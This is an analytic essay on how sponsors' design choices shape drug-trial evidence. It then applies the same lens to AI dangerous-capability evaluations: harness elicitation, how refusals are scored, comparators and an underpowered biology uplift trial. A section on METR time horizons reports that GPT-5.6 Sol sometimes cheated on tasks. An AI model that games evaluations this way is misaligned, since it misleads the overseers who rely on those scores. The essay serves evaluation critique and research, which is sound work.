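In October 2018, FDA asked its advisers whether companies should have to rule out an unacceptable increase in heart risk for every new diabetes drug, even when earlier trials had shown no sign of a problem. They voted 10 to 9 in favour. But according to FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019), the committee agreed that the guidance had been good for patients and doctors, and some members who voted against the requirement objected to the wording about drugs with no sign of a problem.

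Most advisers did favour replacing the two-stage system, and many supported a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. By the formula above, a limit of 1.5 would take about 256 events, twice as many as FDA had required before approval but fewer than half as many as the final limit required. Members also worried that results from high-risk patients might not apply to others, and that the focus on heart attacks and strokes neglected heart failure and kidney disease.

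FDA went further than most of these suggestions. In March 2020, it withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), which sets no general limit on the risk ratio. Instead, it asks for minimum amounts of experience with the drug before approval:

- 4,000 patient-years of treatment in phase 3 trials
- 1,500 patients treated for at least a year, and 500 for at least two years
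- 500 patients with moderate or severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over the age of 65

A patient can count towards more than one of the groups in the last line, but at least 1,200 patients should belong to one or more of them. Independent experts should still judge heart events, and the FDA can ask for a minimum number of events if it has a specific concern.

The new numbers are large by the standards of guideline E1, which calls for only 100 patients treated for a year. They should make it easier to notice an unexpected illness that is otherwise rare, but they help less in detecting a modest increase in heart attacks. If 1% of patients have a heart event each year and the comparison group is as large as the treated group, 4,000 patient-years on the drug would yield about 80 events across both groups. A harmless drug would then have about a 75% chance of meeting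 the old limit of 1.8, but only a 22% chance of meeting the limit of 1.3.

FDA made the change because none of the completed trials had found an increase in heart attacks and similar events. Its advisers had also urged it to base requirements after approval on signs of risk in each drug's own trials. This saves money if those trials can produce a reliable warning, but the trials before 2008 had often been too small to do so. To guard against this, the draft requires companies to include more patients who are likely to have heart problems. In May 2026, more than six years later, FDA's website still marked the document as a draft.

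### What one case can show

After the 2008 guidance, the number of heart events in the safety data rose from a few dozen per drug to hundreds or more than a thousand. This supports the theory that companies choose how much to learn about harm partly according to what their audience demands. It does not show that they had avoided larger trials for fear of finding harm, because a company with a safe drug would also want to avoid the expense of such trials.

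Theory also predicts that companies will do about as much as the rule requires and no more, and some trials fit that prediction. Novo Nordisk designed SUSTAIN-6, run before semaglutide's approval, to continue until at least 122 events had occurred, the number the formula gives for a limit of 1.8. EXAMINE recorded 621, close to the 611 needed for 1.3. But SAVOR-TIMI and LEADER each recorded about twice that many. Their sponsors also hoped to show a benefit, which usually takes more events than ruling out a 30% increase in risk.

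RECORD shows that a strict margin is not enough to make a safety trial conclusive. Its margin of 1.20 was tighter than either of FDA's, and it recorded more primary events than EXAMINE. It still did not settle the argument about heart attacks, because its composite endpoint was too broad, its doctors knew which drug each patient was taking, and reviewers doubted that it had caught every event. FDA's guidance addressed the overly broad endpoint by specifying which events had to count. Later outcome trials were also double-blind, although the guidance had asked only for blinded judging of events.

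It is hard to tell how much of the change FDA caused. The rosiglitazone scandal had made doctors, insurers and courts more suspicious of diabetes drugs, and a company might have run a large heart trial in 2010 to reassure them even without the guidance. FDA could also have used its new power to order such trials one drug at a time. Some of the new classes of diabetes drug then arriving turned out to protect the heart, and their makers would have wanted to prove it. The guidance applied to every new drug for type 2 diabetes at once, which left no similar group of diabetes drugs to serve as a control.

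A better test would compare diabetes drugs with drugs for another common long-term disease, approved in the same years but without fixed limits on heart risk. If the number of heart events recorded in trials had risen only for diabetes drugs, the guidance would be the most likely cause. The withdrawal of the limits in 2020 allows a second test. If companies that expect no heart benefit return to smaller trials while those that expect one continue to run large ones, a general change in medical standards would not easily explain the difference.

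## How much of the sponsor's advantage comes from design

Trials that companies pay for favour their products more often than other trials do. The broadest summary of the evidence, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), combines 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favourable efficacy results, about 64% of the industry-funded ones would.

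Careless research does not seem to explain the sponsor's advantage. Industry-funded studies did about as well as others on randomization, follow-up and complete reporting of outcomes, and they were more often properly blinded. Cochrane therefore concludes that standard checks for bias cannot explain the advantage. But those checks mostly cover how a trial was run, so a well-run trial that used too low a dose of a rival drug could pass all of them. The advantage could therefore come from design, but it could equally come from better drugs or from failed trials that companies never published.

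Some of the advantage also comes from how studies are written up. In industry-funded studies, the conclusions matched the results less often than in other studies. Cochrane had only four papers to combine on harms, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to be useful.

### Statins against their competitors

Comparing industry-funded trials with all others can hide a large effect of sponsorship when two companies make competing drugs. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another statin or a different kind of drug. It treated the newer statin as the test drug, or the only statin if there was just one. Industry-funded trials favoured the test drug about as often as the other trials did.

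Among the 95 industry-funded trials, however, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were 20 times as high when its maker funded the trial (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 93). The odds of a favourable conclusion were 35 times as high. If 20% of the trials funded by other companies favoured the test drug, an odds ratio of 20 would mean that 83% of those funded by its maker did. Even the interval's lower limit of 4.4 would mean 52%. Many of the other companies presumably made the competing drug, so their trials lowered the overall share of industry-funded results that favoured the test drug.

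All but three of the 192 trials that Bero and colleagues analysed measured only surrogates such as cholesterol, so a preference for surrogates cannot explain why different funders got different results. Differences between the drugs might explain it, since the maker of a powerful statin can fund a fair comparison with a weak one and get a favourable result. The analysis combined many different pairs of drugs, so such comparisons could have contributed to the sponsors' advantage.

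### Better drugs or easier comparisons

To settle a lawsuit brought by New York State, GSK agreed in 2004 to publish the results of all its trials, which made it possible to study the company's successes and failures together. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Treatment Success in Cancer*, used these records to compare GSK's phase 3 cancer trials with those of a publicly funded Canadian research group from 1980 to 2010. They included unpublished trials from both, but left out non-inferiority and equivalence trials.

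| | GSK | Public group |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of treatments | 50 | 84 |
| New treatment significantly better | 42% | 25% |
| Investigators judged the new treatment better | 80% | 44% |
| Significant results in placebo trials | 11 of 11 | 3 of 10 |

Placebo trials account for nearly all the gap in significant results. Without them, the new treatment won about a quarter of each sponsor's comparisons. GSK did not use placebo or untreated controls more often than the public group, but its treatments won every placebo trial it ran. This could mean GSK had better drugs, or that it used placebo when the answer was already fairly clear.

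These explanations are hard to separate because about three-quarters of GSK's comparisons concerned anti-nausea drugs, including the very successful ondansetron, while only 17% of the public group's did. Among anti-nausea drugs alone, the two sponsors' average results were nearly the same, but there were too few trials to rule out a difference.

GSK's advantage also disappeared over the three decades. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that very effective new drugs became harder to find, and that criticism of industry trials may have changed how companies designed them.

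A high success rate can be a sign of good management. Fries and Krishnan argue that companies should screen out weak drugs early, so that the final trial usually succeeds. Djulbegovic and colleagues, who discuss this argument, worry that if the sponsor's name is enough to predict the winner, some patients receive a treatment already expected to be worse, and nobody learns much. Early screening makes success more likely, but it does not make the final trial any better at detecting a poor drug that slipped through.

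### Paying for research that already suits the company

Companies can also shape the evidence by choosing whom to fund. Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting any individual researcher, as long as researchers use different methods and the field rewards success.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes the argument's main example, the heart-rhythm drugs that CAST later found to be deadly. Some researchers judged such drugs by whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, and others by whether they reduced deaths. Industry funded the studies of irregular heartbeats. Such funding lets the researchers who receive it publish more, run larger studies and train more students.

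Suppose 50 research teams measure heartbeats, 50 measure deaths, and each runs one trial a year. If a company pays every heartbeat team to run two more trials a year, the share of trials that measure heartbeats rises from 50% to 75%, although no team has changed its methods. All the researchers could truthfully say that the company did not influence their designs.

Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with other restrictions. For example, a public funder might favor researchers with strong publication records that industry money helped to build. The evidence, historical cases and a formal model, shows that this kind of selection can happen but not how much of the sponsor's advantage it explains.

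### The same two drugs with different funders

A sponsor's drug may do better in trials because it is a better drug, so Oostrom compares differently funded trials of the same two treatments. Wyeth, for example, funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

The main analysis covers 509 published, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. It has four steps:

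1. For each drug in each trial, Oostrom records whether its maker was involved, for example by funding the trial, employing an author or having financial ties to one.
2. The drug's efficacy is its result minus the result for placebo, or for the least effective treatment if there was no placebo. For antidepressants, the result is the share of patients whose symptom score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks.
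3. Oostrom converts the results into standard deviations, which puts antidepressants and antipsychotics on the same scale.
4. Within each pair of treatments, Oostrom compares the drug's efficacy with and without its maker's involvement, and then averages over all the pairs.

In placebo trials involving the maker of paroxetine, 47% of patients improved on the drug and 31% on placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the only trial without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points. The sponsor's advantage is therefore 14 points, but this estimate means little by itself because it relies on that single trial. Similar calculations favoured the sponsor in 31 of 42 combinations of drugs.

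On average, a drug did 0.17 standard deviations better when its maker was involved (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.27). This advantage was 49% of the average efficacy in the data, which was 0.35. For pairs of drugs tested only in industry-funded trials, the advantage was larger, at 0.25, as one would expect when competing companies each favor their own drug. It fell to 0.10 when Oostrom either gave larger trials more weight or left out trials from before 1991. The advantage is fairly well established, but its size is less certain.

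### The 4% that design explains

Oostrom then estimated how much of the advantage came from a trial's measured features: dose, length, number of patients, dropout rate, and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness. For each drug, Oostrom identified the features associated with better results and used them to predict how well the drug would do in each trial. If sponsors had chosen features that favoured their drugs, the predictions should have been higher for sponsored drugs.

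The measured design features explain an estimated 0.006 standard deviations, or only 4%, of the sponsor's advantage. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −38% to 45%, so these features could explain almost half of the advantage or could have worked against sponsors. The estimate also leaves out many of the choices in which sponsors have the most freedom.

| Choice | Treatment in Oostrom's analysis |
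|---|---|
| Comparator | Held fixed |
| Endpoint | Same standard measure wherever possible |
| Dose, length and number of patients | Measured |
| Patients' age, sex and severity of illness | Measured |
| Patients' other illnesses and willingness to take the drug | Not measured |
| Monitoring during treatment | Not measured |
| Ability to detect harm | Not studied |

The choice of comparator is the most important omission from the 0.17 estimate. Oostrom's *Online Appendix* reports that when a company tested its own drug, the comparator it chose was on average 0.13 standard deviations less effective than those in other trials of the same drug, judged by how the comparators had done elsewhere. Weaker comparators could therefore add an advantage about three-quarters as large as the 0.17, which excludes their effect by construction.

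The sponsor's advantage did not grow when Oostrom let the comparator vary. It was about 0.18 both for trials with exactly the same set of treatments and for all trials of the same drug. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial contribution from weaker comparators. When Oostrom also let the drug vary, the advantage rose to 0.38. Companies do test more effective drugs, but part of the increase comes from including placebo groups, which have no sponsor and do worse.

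### Trials that nobody published

Oostrom found results for 77 unpublished trials. Better results made publication noticeably more likely for drugs tested with their maker's involvement, but made little difference for other drugs. This is publication bias, in which a trial's result affects whether it is published.

To estimate how many more trials might be missing, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Only 23% had results in the data, which suggests that about four trials exist for every one with available results. The effect on the sponsor's advantage depends on what one assumes about the missing results.

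| Assumption about the missing trials | Fall in the sponsor's advantage |
|---|---|
| Only the 77 known unpublished trials are missing | 20% |
| There are four trials like each of those 77 | about 50% |
| There are four trials for each one in the whole sample | about 90% |

The last estimate counts each known unpublished trial 19 times, so it depends heavily on whether the undiscovered trials resemble the 77 known ones. Some of the undiscovered trials may have stopped for lack of patients, and their results may not have been especially bad. Trials registered after 2005 may also be a poor guide to how many went missing in the 1980s. Oostrom describes the calculation as rough, with large standard errors. It supports the 90% figure less well than the broader claim that missing trials matter a great deal.

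Publication and design partly overlap as explanations, because small trials are more useful to a company that can leave unfavorable results unpublished. Suppose the standard drug is known to help 50% of patients and a company's new drug helps 45%. In a single trial of 1,000 patients on the new drug, the chance that more than half improve is less than one in 1,000. If the company instead runs 20 trials of 50 patients, more than half will improve in about four of them, and it can publish only those four. In simulations by Weatherall and colleagues, an interested party that publishes selectively misleads policymakers most by dividing its data into the smallest possible studies. Oostrom's method would attribute most of this advantage to publication, even though the company chose the size of its trials with selective publication in mind.

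In 2005, leading medical journals began to require pre-registration, which means entering a trial in a public registry before the first patient enrols. The sponsor's advantage was 0.22 standard deviations before the change and about 0.07 in trials published afterwards. It was close to zero in pre-registered trials, although there were few of them.

Registration makes a trial harder to hide, but it does not stop a company from choosing a weak comparator or a convenient dose. The fall in the sponsor's advantage in psychiatry trials therefore suggests that hidden results had been a large part of that advantage. But other things also changed, including a 2007 law that required companies to report results. GSK's advantage in cancer trials shrank too, even though Djulbegovic and colleagues had counted its unpublished trials all along, so greater openness may not fully explain the fall in psychiatry.

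### From phase 2 to phase 3

In the American registry, industry-funded trials also report significant results more often in phase 3, when the financial stakes are higher, than in phase 2. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, analysed the main outcomes of pre-approval drug trials. Among industry-funded trials, 45.7% of results were significant in phase 2 and 70.6% in phase 3. For other sponsors, the share was about 35% in both phases.

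If companies were adjusting their analyses to get just past the 5% significance threshold, we would expect a spike in barely significant results, but Adda and colleagues found none. They did find more significant results than expected in phase 3 trials by smaller companies, which suggests that some of these companies withheld disappointing results.

Companies also drop drugs that do badly in phase 2. Adda and colleagues matched phase 2 trials with later phase 3 trials of the same drug for the same disease to estimate how a good early result affected the chance of continuing. They then gave more weight to the phase 2 results most likely to lead to a phase 3 trial. This selection accounted for about half of the increase in significant results from phase 2 to phase 3 across industry. For the ten largest companies, it accounted for all but 3.4 of the 21.9 percentage points, and the remainder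 was not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that large companies' phase 3 success comes partly from dropping weak drugs, but it is less informative about design. The calculation assumes that a phase 3 trial will on average produce evidence as strong as a similar phase 2 trial did. But phase 3 trials are usually larger, which strengthens the evidence, and lucky phase 2 results tend not to repeat, which weakens it. Companies were also well ahead of other sponsors in phase 2, and dropping weak drugs between the two phases cannot explain that lead. The method would not detect the effect of easy comparators if companies used equally easy ones in both phases.

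### How the theory's predictions fare

Most of these studies measure how often sponsors get favorable results, or how favorable those results are, whereas persuasion theory is about how much a trial could reveal. An honestly reported study with only a 20% chance of detecting a real harm would add nothing to the advantage that Oostrom measures, but the theory predicts that a company would run such a study if its readers ignored statistical power.

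Missing trials also matter less in theory than they seem to in practice, because rational readers allow for them. Oostrom estimates that removing the sponsor's advantage would reduce the number of approved drugs from 23 of the 30 in the sample to about 21, but only if regulators do not already allow for missing trials. If missing trials explain most of the advantage in psychiatry, the choice of a less informative test is not the main explanation there.

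The evidence moderately supports the prediction that companies give their trials ample statistical power to detect benefit. Industry-funded trials are usually larger than others and succeed more often in phase 3. But they also succeed more often because companies drop weak drugs before that phase, and Oostrom found no clear difference in size between sponsored and other trials of the same pair of drugs.

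Companies also seem to choose easier tests, as predicted, although the gain may be modest. Suboptimal control arms were much more common in industry cancer trials than in academic ones, and sponsors of psychiatric drugs chose weaker competitors to test against. Companies also use surrogate endpoints more often, but by the earlier estimate this adds only about 2 percentage points to their success rate. The doses in the antipsychotic trials look suspicious, but the large review of cancer trials found no general advantage from non-standard control treatments.

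Tests of harm are weak, as the theory predicts, but this is poor evidence that companies choose weak tests strategically, because independent researchers' tests of harm are often weak too. The diabetes trials give better evidence. Companies collected far more heart events once FDA set its limits, although only some stopped near the required number. Support for the prediction is good but incomplete, because there is no comparison group for this change.

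Evidence is scarcest on whether companies that are confident in their drugs choose harder tests. Encorafenib's maker did well in Germany after testing its drug against demanding comparators, and GSK ran many cancer trials against active treatments without winning them. But nobody has measured how confident these companies were beforehand. High success rates in trials against competitors, including the non-inferiority trials that Flacco and colleagues counted, could reflect justified confidence or easy tests.

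### Evidence that would separate strategy from other motives

The most useful evidence would link what a company knew about its drug to the trial design it then chose. Adda and colleagues have published their set of matched phase 2 and phase 3 trials, and researchers could add each trial's comparator, dose and endpoint. If companies choose strategically, those with weak phase 2 results should choose easier phase 3 designs than those with strong results, even when the harder design costs no more and the regulator would accept either, a pattern that habit and cost would not produce. Researchers would have to compare drugs for the same disease, because a placebo group can be harder to justify when a drug is very promising.

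A public funder could test whether cost is the obstacle by offering to pay for extra patients or a better comparator. A company that mainly wanted to save money should accept. If a company refused, that would suggest it did not want to know what the better trial would show, unless the larger trial would also delay approval. Some improvements cost almost nothing, such as letting the comparator's manufacturer recommend its dose, so a company that regularly refused them could not blame the cost.

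Mergers offer a way to test whether companies choose comparator doses out of habit. Suppose a company has used a rival's drug as a comparator for years and then buys the rival. If it then gives the drug at a different dose to the same kind of patients, with no new evidence about the best dose, habit cannot explain the change.

It is harder to tell whether companies are meeting regulators' demands or acting strategically, because a strategic company also responds to rules. The difference should appear in the choices that the rules leave open. Europe's joint assessments, for example, already specify comparators. Having to use a better comparator should not affect the choice of dose or patients if companies are only doing what regulators ask, but if they are acting strategically, some would test the required comparator at a less effective dose or in patients who respond poorly to it.

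## The same design choices in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

AI developers also run tests that could show their own products to be harmful. A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model can cause serious harm, or help a person cause it, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer system. In some assessments, the model answers questions or completes tasks by itself. Others, called uplift trials, randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without a model's help.

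Like a drug company, the developer has to choose a comparator, an endpoint, participants and a sample size. The equivalent of the dose is elicitation, the effort put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training.

### From test result to release

AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and apply stronger safeguards to models that reach them. They report the test results in a system card, a document they publish with a new model.

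OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the thresholds the company applied to Astra, its most capable widely released model. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. It still released the model, but with stronger protections, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first.

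An inconclusive result can also lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out the model giving a dangerous level of help with biological weapons. Anthropic therefore released it under stricter protections, called ASL-3.

A result below the threshold spares the developer some of these restrictions, so the test resembles a drug company's study of a suspected harm.

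| Choice | Options in an AI test | Options that tend to make a model look safer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Internet only, an older model, human experts | An older model that already gives much of the same help |
| Dose | Tools, computing budget, number of attempts, safeguards on or off | Few tools, short runs, safeguards on |
| Endpoint | Exam questions, written plans, laboratory work | A long task that counts only if every step succeeds |
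| Participants | Novices, students, experts | People too inexperienced to use the model's advice |
| Size | Number of people or tasks | A small number, if readers take "no significant uplift" to mean "no uplift" |

### Compared with what?

In an uplift trial, a strong comparator makes the model look safer, whereas a drug looks better against a weak one. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 18% with last year's model and 20% with the new one. The new model doubles the success rate compared with the internet alone, but raises it by only a ninth compared with last year's model.

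Both comparisons are useful. The first shows how much AI has added to the danger, and the second shows how much one more release would add to what people can already get. But a developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could report a one-ninth rise in the success rate every time, and after seven releases the rate would have doubled. The same problem arises when each in a series of slightly worse drugs is tested against the one before it.

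Anthropic has used several comparators. In its 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the control group had only basic internet resources. A later virology trial had both a control group and a group using an older model, so readers can see how much the new model helps in total and how much more it helps than the older one. According to *Section 2*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for the best way of using Mythos Preview.

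Anthropic based its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, partly on a comparison with another of its own models, Claude Mythos 5. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more risk in this area than Mythos 5, and applied the same protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5, and found Sonnet 5 less capable on every automated test of AI research.

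Comparing weaker models with the company's strongest one avoids the gradual drift in the example, but it relies heavily on the assessment of the strongest one. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not help enough with novel weapons to cross the company's higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If that judgment was wrong, finding that another model is no more dangerous than Mythos 5 is less reassuring than it seems.

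When a model takes a test alone, the comparator is often a group of human experts. OpenAI sets three of its four High thresholds in biology at about the score of the 80th-percentile expert. On one set of questions about laboratory mistakes, the threshold comes from 12 scientists, so it depends heavily on the third- and fourth-best scores. For the fourth test, OpenAI takes the experts' most common answer to each question, which gives a threshold of 80%. A group's most common answer is often better than a typical member's, so this threshold is probably harder to reach than an average expert's score.

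### How hard the testers try

ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark unrelated to dangerous capabilities, provides an unusually clear measurement of how much elicitation can affect a model's score. It puts a model in unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, each obtained with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

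| Harness | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter: the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations | 99.9% | $19,000 |

If this had been a test of dangerous capabilities with a threshold of 80%, the choice of harness would have decided whether Astra crossed it. The better harness was also cheaper, so cost would not have justified using the weaker one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none.

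OpenAI had already seen the effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its score. A developer has every reason to look for such settings when a high score is good publicity. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure, which many news reports then compared with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW, which had made the same comparison itself, points out that the two scores came from different tests. Comparing them is much like comparing a full dose of one drug with a low dose of another.

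Time limits can matter as much as software. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, and gave it web access, the highest reasoning setting and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. That success was against a version without some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to defeat the official release.

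Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's experts reported that Astra had broken into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The difference matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold is about attacks on hardened targets. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, but it also used different targets, so elicitation may not explain the difference in results.

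Developers also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with them on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model while the safeguards work, and testing with them off shows what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but described the cyber safeguards on Fable 5, the protected version, as effective at detecting cyber use.

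For its Critical tests in biology, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. This version scored higher than the ordinary one on a test of predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 versus 0.42), but lower on a protein test (0.35 versus 0.40). OpenAI reported the higher score and compared it with the threshold, which is sensible in a test for harm.

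Extra training is another form of elicitation, and can be much harder for an outsider to imitate. Anthropic notes that it did not train Opus 5 for cyber tasks, so the model's results on cyber tests may understate what it could do after such training. OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound because more prompting, training or time might improve performance.

### Exam questions and real tasks

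Exam questions serve as surrogate endpoints in AI testing. They are quick, cheap and safe, but a developer wants to know whether a model helps people make a weapon, and someone who gets correct answers from it may still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI's four biology tests for High capability all consist of questions about laboratory problems. Astra exceeded the threshold on three, after an adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company says trials in real laboratories might eventually change this conclusion.

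OpenAI's Critical tests are further from the danger they are meant to measure. In one, a model has to predict which changes to a harmless virus's shell will still let it assemble properly. In another, it has to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. These tests would be good surrogates if models that got better at them also got correspondingly better at designing dangerous viruses, but checking that directly would be unsafe.

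How a developer scores the answers can also change the result. Models sometimes refuse questions about dangerous biology, and the tester then has to decide how to count the refusals. The table gives Astra's scores on two tests. The figures that leave out refusals can be calculated from the two that OpenAI published.

| Treatment of refusals | Virology: 322 questions, threshold 31% | Hands-on knowledge: 60 questions, threshold 80% |
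|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 56% | 63% |
| Leave out | 60% | 86% |
| Count as right | 63% | 90% |

Counting refusals as wrong would have put Astra below the threshold on the second test. OpenAI estimated the model's ability from the last row, because a model that refuses may know the answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, left refusals out. Either method is safer than treating a refusal as ignorance, though OpenAI's would exaggerate the ability of a model that refused everything.

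The way testers score repeated attempts also affects the result. Irregular found that Astra solved nine of ten long hacking tasks at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try many times without being caught, and the second to one who has a single chance.

The choice of scoring rule can matter even more when a model cheats. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on these tasks, and METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways.

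| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success could credit the model with a skill it does not have. Discarding these attempts is like removing patients who broke a drug trial's protocol, and here it left no data for several informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

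### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do laboratory work, the outcome that exam questions are a substitute for. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomized them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks resembling the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they were to produce was harmless.

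The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| People who succeeded | With AI models (77) | Internet only (76) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

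The seemingly reassuring result in the first row depends on nine people. At the 2.5% false-alarm rate usual in drug trials, a trial with about 76 people in each arm would have only about a 28% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 320 people in each arm.

Hong and colleagues' own calculation is slightly more favourable. They tested only for an improvement, so they allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. They put the power at 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and at 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 17.5%. They say the trial was underpowered.

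The finding of no significant improvement is therefore only weak evidence against a large benefit. Someone who thought it equally likely that the models doubled the success rate or had no effect would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The exact counts are more informative, because slightly fewer people succeeded with the models than without them. These counts are about 0.4 times as likely if the models doubled the success rate as if they had no effect, which would lower the probability from 50% to just under 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

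Like the smaller drug safety studies, the trial had too few events to rule out a large harm. Suppose the models have no effect. A trial would then need almost 90 completions of the core sequence to have a 90% chance of ruling out that they doubled the rate of completion, according to the formula behind FDA's old limits for diabetes drugs.

### Why the trial turned out too small

The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and planned for 90% power to detect that difference, which required about 75 people per arm. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately also overestimated completion, predicting 12% and 27%. RECORD, the rosiglitazone trial, likewise had fewer heart events than its planners expected.

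Even with the right success rates, the trial would have been designed to find only a very large effect. If 18.8% of people had succeeded with the internet alone, the trial would have had only about a 39% chance of detecting a 50% increase.

The choice of endpoint made the shortage of events worse. Composite endpoints in heart trials gain statistical power by counting any one of several events, but the core sequence endpoint counted only people who succeeded at all three tasks. This is the right endpoint for testing whether someone could make a virus, but it makes a small amount of help hard to measure.

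Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that the help has some positive effect at 85.5%. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, 21 of which were completed more often by the AI group than by the control group. Anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

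The statistically significant result for growing cells also calls for caution. The analysis excluded people who missed too many sessions, which could have unbalanced the groups, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. Still, the AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, which makes a modest benefit plausible. The trial's results fit a small benefit better than either no benefit or a transformation in what novices can do, but they are not conclusive.

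Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, led the trial. The funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models, and two philanthropies, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication and was consulted on the design. According to the paper, the funders had no authority over the design. Its acknowledgements include staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, who helped with design and operations.

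These connections are a reason to examine the design carefully, but there is little sign that they produced the weak result. The researchers registered the trial beforehand, kept the people assessing the samples unaware of who had used AI, and published their analysis code. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original threshold, which could have affected the result, but they did this before learning who was in which group.

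### Which people, and how many?

Hong and colleagues admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. This sample suits OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices, but it provides little evidence about the well-resourced groups that worried Anthropic with Mythos 5.

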